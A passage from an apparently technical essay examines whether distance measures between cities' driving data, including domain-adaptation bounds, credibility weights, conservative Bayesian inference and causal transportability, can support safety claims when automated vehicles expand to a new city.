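Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, made a much larger comparison, of 12 measures of distance across 130 moves between collections of text. They used a small language model for three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names and judging sentiment. For each task, they calculated the correlation between the distance and the loss of performance, where 1 would mean that the loss rises exactly in line with the distance and 0 that the two are unrelated.

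| Measure of distance | Word types | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that tells the two domains apart | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence of word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (one version) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

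The maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many functions of the inputs, and the cosine distance compares the directions of two lists of numbers. As in the review experiment, domains count as similar under most of these measures if the same inputs occur equally often in both.

The distances predict the loss only weakly. With a straight-line prediction of loss from distance, a correlation of 0.5 leaves 87% of the original spread in the losses unexplained, and even 0.72 leaves about 70%. Cosine distance, a popular measure, was almost useless. The best measure was different for each task, and Kashyap and colleagues could identify it only after seeing the losses, so someone facing a new task wouldn't know which to choose.

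Kashyap and colleagues also checked whether each collection of text was a separate domain. By most of their measures the collections overlapped, with many texts at least as close to another collection as to their own. Cities probably overlap in the same way. Jang points out that downtown Phoenix is near suburban Phoenix, but driving there is more like driving in downtown Austin. A single distance between two cities can hide differences between the districts within each city.

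Part of the loss may have nothing to do with distance. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates the loss caused by training in a different domain from the loss caused by the new domain being harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is right 95% of the time in the old city and 85% in the new one, and that a system trained in the new city is right there 88% of the time. Then seven points of the ten-point loss come from the new city being harder, and three come from training elsewhere.

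In the experiments, which used language tasks, distance predicted the performance lost by training elsewhere better than it predicted the total loss of performance. The difference in difficulty strongly predicted the total loss. An operator making a safety claim cares about the total loss, because errors endanger passengers whether they come from training elsewhere or from the new city being harder. In Theorem 2, the difficulty of the new city appears only in λ, through the errors that the best joint rule makes there.

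### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

Other methods predict the loss of performance from a classifier's confidence in each answer. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* introduces one of them, *average thresholded confidence*. Suppose a classifier is wrong 4% of the time in the old domain, and 4% of its answers there have a confidence below 0.7. If 9% of its answers in the new domain fall below 0.7, the method predicts an error rate of 9%. It treats two domains as similar if the classifier is equally confident in both.

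On most of the image and text benchmarks in the 2022 experiments, the predicted accuracy differed from the true accuracy by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. Earlier methods usually had at least twice that error. Errors were larger when the new domain contained new kinds of object within a familiar class. On four such benchmarks, the average error was 7 to 18 points, compared with 21 to 32 points for the earlier methods.

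An operator with several past expansions might want to fit a line relating some measure of distance to accuracy in known domains, then use it to predict accuracy in a new one. The same experiments tested this method, using the drop in the classifier's average confidence as the measure of distance. The researchers fitted the line on shifts that involved only familiar kinds of object. When they applied it to new kinds of object, its predictions were off by about 13 points on average. That was better than using the confidence drop with no fitted line (24 points), but worse than average thresholded confidence (10 points), which needs no labels from other domains. A curve fitted to past cities may fail similarly if the next city differs from them in a new way.

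The average miss also doesn't show whether the predicted error was too high or too low. Rosenfeld and Garg checked how often each method's predicted error was at least as high as the true error across 11 image benchmarks. They compared earlier methods with their own bound, which uses the trained critic described above. The table shows their results for ordinary training, with all misses in percentage points. One of the methods, confidence optimal transport, pairs up confidence scores between domains to compare them.

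| Method | Average miss | Share of cases where the true error was no higher than predicted | Average miss in the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| Critic using all the network's features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic using only the network's outputs | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
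| The same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

The most accurate predictions were too optimistic in about 70% of cases. The bounds that nearly always held were loose by 15 to 28 points on average. Some of this looseness comes from small test sets, a few of which had as few as 68 images. At the 99% confidence that Rosenfeld and Garg used, the sampling term for 68 images is about 18 points even with unlimited source data. They call bounds based on the HΔH-divergence usually vacuous, so a bound that is 15 points too high is an improvement. The bounds in the robot experiment of Majumdar and colleagues were also 10 to 20 points too high.

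Crashes are so rare that an operator needs much smaller errors than these. Even the 0.1-point misses in the fifth row amount to about 1,100 errors per million predictions.

The critic method also did worse on networks trained to make the old and new domains look alike. There, the version that uses only the network's outputs held in 75% of cases instead of 98.9%. Johansson and colleagues pointed out this weakness of such training.

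Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to make the earlier methods more cautious by calculating a correction from all the benchmarks except one and testing it on the one left out. The corrected predictions came close to the intended reliability but did not reach it, and their average misses became larger than those of the critic method. An operator who adds a margin based on past cities is making the same kind of correction from fewer cases.

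### Driving policies moved between cities

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* measures, in simulation, what happens when a driving policy moves to another city. The policy learned to imitate human drivers from 3,200 nine-second recordings made in Boston. It was then tested on Singapore's streets, in situations taken from recordings there. It succeeded if it brought the car to its destination in time.

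| Policy tested in Singapore | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Keep a constant velocity | 19% |
| Trained on Boston recordings | 42% |
| Trained on Singapore recordings | 55% |
| Human drives, converted into the simulator's set of actions | 88% |
| Trained on Boston recordings, then adapted using Singapore's map | 87–94% |

The policy trained in Boston did 13 percentage points worse than the one trained in Singapore. But the Singapore policy also failed 45% of the time, so much of the shortfall came from too little training data rather than the change of city. A commercial system with millions of miles of driving could lose much more or much less than 13 points.

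The last row shows the effect of training in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. Copies of the Boston policy practised there by driving among one another, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. Failures in which the car left the road fell from 36% of test drives to 0.9%, and failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The same training in Boston, without Singapore's map, helped far less. The two cities differ in road layout and in which side of the road people drive on, so much of the loss came from attributes that an operator can look up before it arrives.

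The simulation is much less informative about other road users. In the main tests the same policy controlled every moving vehicle, so no car behaved like a local driver. The researchers acknowledge that a map does not capture local driving culture, and they don't claim that the policies are ready for real roads. In the first section's terms, the study tests whether differences in attributes reduce performance, not whether similar attributes lead to similar accident rates. Its main comparison also doesn't use a measured distance that could have predicted the 13-point loss.

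The results do show a weakness of any distance that is the same in both directions, such as the HΔH-divergence or the total variation distance. The Singapore policy failed in 63% of test drives in Boston, while the Boston policy failed in 58% of those in Singapore. Collisions played a part in 11% of the drives in Boston but only 4% of those in Singapore. Neither distance could predict these differences, which may arise simply because Boston is harder for these policies.

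The same paper summarises other research on moving driving systems between cities, with broadly consistent results. One group found that state-of-the-art models for predicting the paths of road users performed poorly in new cities even after training on large datasets. In a 2025 study, collision rates rose substantially when researchers moved driving planners to a new city without retraining. The British company Wayve reported in 2025 that large models can drive in new cities that are close enough to their training data, but need local recordings where traffic patterns are distinctly different. That statement comes close to a similarity claim, but an operator would need to know how closely a new city must match the training data.

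### A learned similarity score for cities

Unlike the simulations, Jang's insurance-pricing study of June 2026 uses real crashes and measures how similar cities are. It covers 648 crashes that Waymo reported in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin over an estimated 116 million miles. An insurer has to set a price before an operator has any record in a new city, so it faces much the same problem as a safety assessor.

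Those crashes were not used to learn the similarity score. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 cells about 460 metres across, and the neural network turned each cell's map, census and crash data into 32 numbers. Training paired each cell at random with one whose crash frequency for human drivers was within 10% of its own, then adjusted the network so that the cell's numbers were closer to its partner's than to those of other cells. The score for a pair of cities comes from the distance between their average cells.

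Two cities are therefore similar by this measure if human drivers have fatal crashes about equally often on the kinds of streets each city has. Few cells of that size will have had more than a handful of fatal crashes in five years, so many of the matches are probably due to chance. Jang also acknowledges that the score may miss risks specific to automated vehicles, such as trouble with construction zones or emergency vehicles.

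The scale of the score has no fixed meaning either. Jang set it so that the median pair among the seven cities would score 0.5. The 0.91 for Phoenix and Austin means that they are much more alike than most of the other pairs, not that 91% of Phoenix's evidence applies in Austin. Adding another city could change that number.

### What the credibility weights mean

Jang also reports *credibility weights* of 0.12 to 0.46 for the four cities. These are a standard tool of insurance mathematics for combining a city's own crash rate with the average of all the cities. If Z is the weight, then:

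estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Phoenix's own rate is 2.90 crashes per million miles, and the average is 5.59. Phoenix's own rate has a weight of 0.46, so its estimated rate is 4.37. Austin's own rate is 10.15 but has a weight of only 0.12, so its estimate is 6.12, close to the average.

The weight on a city's own record rises with the miles driven there and does not depend on the similarity score. The formula is Z = m/(m + K), where m is the mileage. K reflects how much the rate varies within a city, between software versions and between quarters of the year, relative to how much it varies from one city to another. Jang's figures imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record counts for half of the estimate only after 56 million miles. Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta would get a weight of 13%, and a city with one million miles would get less than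 2%.

For a city with no miles, this formula gives the average of the other cities. Using that average would amount to claiming that the cities are similar without measuring it, because the formula treats every city as a random draw from the same pool. Jang's fuller model replaces this assumption with the similarity score, so the estimate for a new city depends most on the cities it resembles.

### What four cities can validate

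Jang used the fuller model to predict crash rates for Miami, Boston and Denver before any driving there. The median predictions were 0.68, 1.18 and 0.98 crashes per million miles, all far below 2.90, the lowest rate in any of the four existing cities. The most likely reason is that the formula leaves out the effect of the software version, which the model estimates separately. That effect multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in nearly all the crashes. Including it would bring the predictions to roughly 4, 7 and 6, within the range of the existing cities.

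The crash rate estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250. Even the narrowest interval, Denver's, spans a factor of about 19.

Jang tested whether the similarity score helps by leaving out each of the four cities in turn, fitting the models to the other three, and checking how much probability each model gave to the missing city's crash count. The results are log-likelihoods, where closer to zero is better.

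| Model | Total for the four cities |
|---|---|
| One crash rate for every city | −133.2 |
| Cities differ, but none is more alike than another | −28.2 |
| Similarity from human crash frequency alone | −29.6 |
| Learned similarity score | −30.2 |
| Similarity from a plain distance between city features | −30.2 |

Allowing the cities to differ improved the model greatly, but adding information about which cities were alike did not improve it further. The model using the learned similarity score did worst on Austin, giving the actual crash count there about a fifth of the probability that the model without similarity gave it. The score rates Austin and Phoenix as very similar, but in Jang's figures Austin has the highest crash rate and Phoenix the lowest. San Francisco and Los Angeles have a similarity score of only 0.54 but almost the same crash rate (6.98 and 7.23).

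The apparent contradiction doesn't show that the score is wrong. It may come mostly from the mileage estimates, because the rates in Austin and Phoenix are much closer with the corrected mileage from the first section. Jang also found that the order of the last four models changed between runs of the fitting procedure.

Jang then simulated cities whose crash rates really did follow the learned score, to see how much data it would take to detect this. With four cities and 648 crashes, the score still showed no advantage over the model without similarity in about a quarter of the simulations. More crashes in the same four cities would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from having only four cities to compare. With 40 crashes per city, it would take about 12 cities to have an 80% chance of showing that the learned score predicts better than a plain distance between city features. That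 would show only which score is better, and the better score could still be far too imprecise for a safety claim.

Waymo operates in more than 12 cities, and the federal crash file that Jang used includes its crashes in Atlanta, Dallas, Houston and several others. Jang left those cities out because Jang had no reliable mileage data for them.

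## Using the theory in a safety argument for a new area

Nobody has yet shown that a measured distance between two cities' data predicts how an automated vehicle's crash rate will change. An operator who wants to use Theorem 2 in a *safety case* (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to run) therefore has to defend each term of the bound separately.

### The similarity claim as five premises

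Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator wants to show that its software will be wrong in at most 4% of its left-turn decisions in a new city. The argument has five premises:

1. **Low source error.** The software is wrong in at most 1% of these decisions in the old city.
2. **Small distance.** Half the HΔH-divergence between the cities is at most 1%.
3. **Small joint error.** Some rule in H has a source error and a target error that add up to at most 2%.
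4. **A fixed system.** The software that will drive in the new city is the same software that earned the record in the old one, and H contains its rule.
5. **Representative data.** The logs used for the source error and the distance are fair samples of driving in the two cities.

By Theorem 2, the error in the new city is then at most 1% + 1% + 2% = 4%. An assessor can dispute this bound only by disputing one of the premises.

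Evidence for the premise of low source error exists before deployment, but it is less simple than it looks, because a log records what happened, whereas source error counts wrong decisions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes this difficulty for a safety monitor, a program that either allows the driving software's plan or intervenes. If the monitor allows the plan, later events show whether that was right. If it brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened, and the answer may not be definitive.

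The same paper shows that when logs record failures without their type, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can dangerously overestimate a system's reliability. For example, four failures recorded for a left turn could be four needless waits or four turns into the path of a lorry.

Assuming that trials are independent can also inflate confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, for long test records, this assumption can give the highest confidence that an assessor's other beliefs allow. Without it, the lowest confidence those beliefs allow grows more slowly as failure-free tests accumulate, reaches a maximum and then falls towards zero. A plausible reason is that a very long run of successes could also come from a system whose tests keep repeating the same outcome.

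One premise of the argument is that the distance between the two cities' data is small. Before the service opens, test drivers can collect the unlabelled logs needed to estimate this distance. But supporting this premise requires an upper bound on the distance, and training a classifier to tell the cities apart gives only a lower bound.

The premise that the joint error is small has the least support before deployment. To support it, the operator can read the new city's traffic code, ask experts whether good driving is the same in both places, and label some decisions from test drives. Unlabelled logs can't provide evidence for it, as the impossibility theorems show.

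One premise of the argument is that the system stays fixed, which the operator can ensure by freezing the software. However, test driving in a new city is likely to reveal faults, and fixing them creates a new release whose source error the old record doesn't measure. Logging the software version with every decision would at least show which part of the record belongs to which release.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires the distribution of the data to match the environment and to be free of biases. Before deployment, public records can provide some reference figures for roads, weather and traffic, but few for how people drive. Test drivers also choose their own routes and hours, which can bias the data.

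Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to measure how well a set of test scenarios represents an area. Their synthetic example sorts 1,600 scenarios into 32 categories, based on two values each for weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. They estimate how often each category occurs in the area by combining observed counts with a prior guess that has the weight of 5 to 20 scenarios. The total variation distance between the test scenarios and the area is then below 0.5%.

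That figure is weak evidence that the method would find a real area to be well represented. The distance is 0.0011 when the guess has a weight of 5, 0.0023 at 10 and 0.0045 at 20, so it would be about zero with no guess. This would happen if the observed counts had the same proportions as the test scenarios, which an operator can't expect of a real city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of an area and sets of test scenarios often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases common to both.

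### What a small labelled sample from the new city adds

An operator that has labelled some decisions in the new city can combine them with the old record. Ben-David and colleagues define a weighted error, in which α is the weight on the new city:

ε<sub>α</sub>(h) = α ε<sub>T</sub>(h) + (1 − α) ε<sub>S</sub>(h)

Their Lemma 4 limits how far this can be from the target error for any rule h in H:

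|ε<sub>α</sub>(h) − ε<sub>T</sub>(h)| ≤ (1 − α)(½ d<sub>HΔH</sub> + λ)

In the proof, subtracting ε<sub>T</sub>(h) from the weighted error leaves (1 − α)(ε<sub>S</sub>(h) − ε<sub>T</sub>(h)). The same triangle inequalities as in Theorem 2 show that ε<sub>S</sub>(h) and ε<sub>T</sub>(h) differ by at most ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub> + λ.

The operator also has to allow for chance in the labelled samples. For one finished rule, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance that doesn't depend on the VC dimension. With m<sub>T</sub> labelled decisions from the new city and m<sub>S</sub> from the old one, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

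ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε̂<sub>α</sub>(h) + (1 − α)(½ d<sub>HΔH</sub> + λ) + √[ (log(1/δ)/2) · (α²/m<sub>T</sub> + (1 − α)²/m<sub>S</sub>) ]

Suppose the operator has a million labelled decisions from the old city, the software is wrong in 1% of the labelled decisions in each city, and ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub> + λ is 3%, as in the five premises. The table shows the limit on the target error at 95% confidence, assuming the decisions are independent.

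| Labelled decisions from the new city | Old city only (α = 0) | Equal weights (α = ½) | New city only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.12% | 8.62% | 13.24% |
| 1,500 | 4.12% | 4.08% | 4.16% |
| 10,000 | 4.12% | 3.12% | 2.22% |

The operator gets the lowest limit by using only the old city's record when it has 100 labelled decisions, and only the new decisions when it has 10,000. Mixing the two records helps only when they are about equally useful, and here it never lowers the limit by as much as 0.1 percentage points. The old record is so large that its sampling error is negligible, so the mixed limit is nearly a weighted average of the other two limits and can't be much lower than both.

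The old record compares less favorably with new-city testing if the software made no errors in the old city. The bound is then 3%, and about 100 independent error-free decisions in the new city give the same limit by direct counting. If each mile counts as one input and a crash as the error, an old record with no crashes and a ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub> + λ of 0.1% gives the same limit as about 3,000 crash-free miles in the new city, however many miles the old record contains.

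Labels from the new city can also show that λ is not small. At α = 0, Lemma 4 implies that λ is at least the difference between the two error rates minus half the divergence. Suppose the software gets 60 of 1,000 labelled decisions wrong in the new city. Its target error is then at least about 4.8% at 95% confidence. Subtracting the 1% source error and the 1% for half the divergence leaves a λ of at least 2.8%, so the operator's 2% estimate of λ was too low.

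Labels can also support the premise that λ is small. The software's own rule is in H, so λ is at most the sum of its error rates in the two cities. If the rule is wrong 1% of the time in each city, λ is at most 2%. But an operator who knows both error rates already knows the target error and doesn't need the bound.

As data from the new area accumulate, old data stay useful for training much longer than for a safety claim. In Ben-David and colleagues' approximation, training should ignore the old data once the number of new-area examples exceeds the VC dimension divided by (½ d<sub>HΔH</sub> + λ)². This cut-off was about 3,130 for the product reviews in the last section. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub> + λ of 3%, it is about 1.1 million, compared with about 1,500 for the safety claim in the table. The cut-off is higher for training because choosing among many rules takes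 far more data than checking one.

### Whether the bound belongs in a safety case

The main reason to include the theory is that it makes the operator commit to its assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, discuss a similar problem in science, where researchers want to apply a study's results to a different population. Researchers usually list threats to such a generalisation, which makes them look careful, but they seldom state the assumptions that would justify it, because an explicit assumption invites criticism. An assessor can challenge "λ is at most 2%" much more easily than "the cities are broadly comparable".

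The bound also shows which data are worth collecting. In the example, labelling 10,000 decisions from the new city would lower the limit from 4.12% to 2.22%, while labelling another million from the old city would lower it only to 4.09%.

λ is hard to criticize because it is abstract. An assessor who reads "drivers in the new city stop at red lights" can think of ways it might be false and go and look, but one who reads "some rule in H has a joint error of at most 2%" has no clear idea what to check. An operator who uses the bound would also have to list the concrete differences that could raise λ, which they could do without the bound.

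The main reason to leave the bound out is that it makes a partly assumed number look fully calculated. Half of the 4% in the example is λ, which nobody measured. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, make the same complaint about the common practice in reliability assessment of picking a convenient probability distribution to represent prior beliefs. The resulting argument can be mathematically correct and still rest on premises that the assessor cannot justify.

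A defender of the bound can reply that an argument in words relies on the same assumption without stating it, while the formula lets an assessor who thinks λ could be 10% see that the limit rises to 12%. This is a good reply if the operator publishes the limit for a range of values of λ and explains which evidence favours which value, but not if the safety case reports only the total. The reply matters little for crashes, because the added terms would have to be a few parts per million and no operator can defend values that small.

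### Proven in use

Safety engineers have other ways to apply evidence from one setting to another. These methods don't use λ, but each needs an assumption that serves a similar purpose.

| Method | Assumption in place of a small λ |
|---|---|
| "Proven in use" rules | The old and new conditions of use are sufficiently similar |
| Confidence from past safe operation | The chance of failure stays the same from one trial to the next |
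| The same, extended to a second area | The new area is no worse than the old one, with a stated probability |
| Causal transportability | Named causal mechanisms are the same in both places |

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets a maker use a component's operating history as evidence that it is "proven in use". OMRON, which makes industrial controls, lists some of the conditions on a support page. The maker must have collected failure data adequately, and the claimed failure rates need a sufficient statistical basis. The assessment must consider how complex the component is, how much it contributes to reducing risk, how serious a failure would be and how new the design is. Driving software does badly on all of these, since it is complex and new and a failure can kill.

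For software, the standard's 2010 edition requires the earlier use to be "sufficiently similar" to the intended one. Ladkin (2013) reports in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that the German national committee considered the criteria inappropriate and that many of the standard's maintainers were dissatisfied with them.

A reply in the same thread, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, explains why some philosophers reject arguments from similarity altogether. Such an argument works only with the right definition of "like", and anyone who has that definition can argue directly that the system works under certain conditions and that the new setting meets them. The writer doubts that anybody has the right definition for many software systems. Theorem 2 offers a definition, in which two areas are alike if the distance and λ are both small, but the operator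 can't check that λ is small without labels.

The similarity rule is more reasonable for the components that the standard was written for. A pressure switch or a conventional program has a specification that gives the right output for each input, wherever the customer installs it. λ is therefore zero if H contains a rule that meets the specification, and only the input frequencies can differ between sites. No specification gives the right output for every traffic scene. If a list of conditions of use left out that City C's drivers often run red lights, City C would look the same as City A.

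### Confidence from past safe operation

Bishop and colleagues study a cautious way to introduce a new system. The operator starts with a small fleet, uses its safe operation as evidence and then expands. They call this approach *confidence bootstrapping* and ask how much confidence each period of safe operation justifies.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a few beliefs about the failure rate, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level". Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which an assessor can rarely justify. Of all the distributions that fit the stated beliefs, the conservative version uses the one that gives the least reassuring answer.

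In a simplified example, an assessor is 90% sure that a system will never cause a crash in its area, and has no opinion about how often it would crash if that is wrong. Before any driving, the assessor can claim only a 90% chance that the first 10 million miles will be crash-free. If the system drives them without a crash, the chance that the next 10 million will also be crash-free is at least 97.4%.

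That figure comes from the worst case for the remaining 10% of belief. If the crash rate were very low, a crash in the next 10 million miles would be unlikely. If it were very high, there would probably have been a crash in the first 10 million miles. The worst case is a rate in between, at which the system has a 49% chance of driving 10 million miles without a crash. Putting all the remaining belief on that rate gives (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49²)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49), or about 97.4%.

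Claims about a limited amount of future driving are much easier to support than claims about a very low failure rate. Bishop and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. A conservative Bayesian analysis reduces this to 69 million miles, but only for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than that driver.

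The calculation treats trips or miles as independent trials with the same probability of failure. This assumption replaces the assumptions that λ and the distance are small. It is easiest to accept for what Bishop and colleagues call Z-type vehicles, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, and hardest for cars sold to millions of people. It can fail completely when the vehicles move to a new city. If the next 10 million miles are driven there, the 97.4% no longer follows, because the crash rate could differ in a way that the first 10 million miles could not have shown.

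Critics of bootstrapping also object that other road users carry the risk while the operator is still gathering its evidence.

The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, described earlier, extends this approach to a second area by adding φ, the assessor's probability that the new area is no worse than the old one. In their example, 500 failure-free scenarios in the old area raise confidence in the new area above its initial 80% before any driving there.

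φ is more relevant to a safety claim than λ because it concerns the actual system's failure rates in the two areas, whereas λ concerns the best rule in a class that may have little to do with the system. φ is also clearly a judgement, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a measurement.

The evidence offered for φ, the belief that the new area is no worse, is that adverse scenarios are rarer there. This evidence is less convincing because it supports φ only if the system copes equally well with each kind of scenario in both areas, an assumption that fails in City C. The belief is also harder to defend when the new area is more difficult. An operator moving from dry City A to rainy City B could not honestly claim that City B is no worse.

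One refinement is to give each kind of situation its own failure probability. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for machine-learning components and updates the confidence for each situation as evidence arrives. An operator could then see which situations in the new city have little evidence, but the operator would still have to assume that a given situation is equally dangerous in both cities.

### Causal transportability

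Pearl and Bareinboim ask when that assumption is justified. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can re-weight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

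Here P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York, y is the outcome, z is age, and do(x) means the researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it. For an automated vehicle, do(x) would mean putting the car on the road, z would be the kind of situation, and y would be a crash. The formula then gives the re-weighted crash rate from an earlier section, such as the 3.70 crashes per million situations for City B.

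Their second example replaces age with language skills, which have no effect on the outcome but are related to age. Suppose the researchers never recorded age, and language skills differ between the cities. If they differ only because New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies directly and re-weighting would be a mistake. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, the researchers do need to adjust. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so the researchers must know why language skills differ to choose the right formula.

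Driving logs contain many such stand-ins. A log might record that the wipers were on, although it is the depth of water on the road that affects the car. If wipers were on twice as often in the new city because its drivers turn them on in drizzle, re-weighting by wiper use would overstate the danger. If the same wiper setting meant heavier rain in the new city, re-weighting would understate it.

In the third example, the treatment itself changes z. The weights must then be the frequencies of each value of z under the treatment, not its frequencies in general. This applies to situations that an automated car creates, such as a queue behind it at a junction. Logs of human driving don't include these situations, so the operator doesn't have the right weights before deployment.

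Pearl and Bareinboim express these assumptions in a *selection diagram*, which shows which variables affect which others and marks each variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. The researcher assumes that the mechanism behind each unmarked variable is the same in both. If every variable is marked, nothing can carry over. When only some are marked, Pearl and Bareinboim describe a procedure for deciding whether the effect in the new population can be derived from the old experiment and the new population's observed data.

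The assumption that replaces a small λ is therefore a set of statements about whether particular mechanisms differ between the cities. An operator could leave the effect of wet tarmac on braking unmarked, because the physics is the same everywhere, but it would have to mark how other drivers behave at a changing light, because customs differ. It then couldn't infer City C's crash rate from City A's record unless it measured something that accounts for the difference, such as how often drivers run the light.

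The causal approach is the easiest of the four to criticise constructively, because an assessor can dispute one mechanism without rejecting the rest. But it needs knowledge that is hard to obtain. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that knowing which mechanisms differ between two populations takes more than drawing a diagram for one of them. The approach also doesn't protect an operator who overlooks a mechanism, and it has no margin for small errors.

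### What regulators and operators do

Current practice mostly avoids numerical claims of this kind. Aviation rules are usually interpreted as limiting catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western regulators ask for evidence that the developer followed high-quality practices, rather than statistical evidence that software design faults meet this target, because nobody could do enough testing to provide it. Britain's nuclear regulator wants statistical testing as part of the argument, but usually for systems with less demanding targets that work alongside other layers of protection.

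In automated driving, the closest official counterpart to the distance term is the requirement for representative data. ISO/PAS 8800 includes this requirement, and a report on trustworthy autonomous vehicles from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre treats representativeness and coverage as measurable properties that testing needs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that the report doesn't specify how to measure them.

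Fraunhofer IESE's method for extending an ODD is qualitative. It links each safety requirement to the parts of the environment it depends on. When the ODD changes, software finds the requirements that engineers need to recheck. Two areas can be compared through shared abstract concepts, such as "Humans at Risk", which covers both people in a warehouse and pedestrians on a street. In the theory's terms, the method looks for reasons why λ might be large. It can find only differences that somebody has modelled, and Fraunhofer IESE reports finding no established methods for modelling an ODD in a way that suits safety engineering.

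Waymo's comparison of each new city with its "proven baseline", which the first section described, is also qualitative.

None of these relies on a divergence bound. Some researchers measure distances between test data and an operating area, but they use the distance to judge the data, not to bound the failure rate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest adding or removing test scenarios until the distance falls below "an acceptable level", but they don't define that level. The 0.5% in their example would add about 5,000 failures per million scenarios to a bound based on total variation distance.
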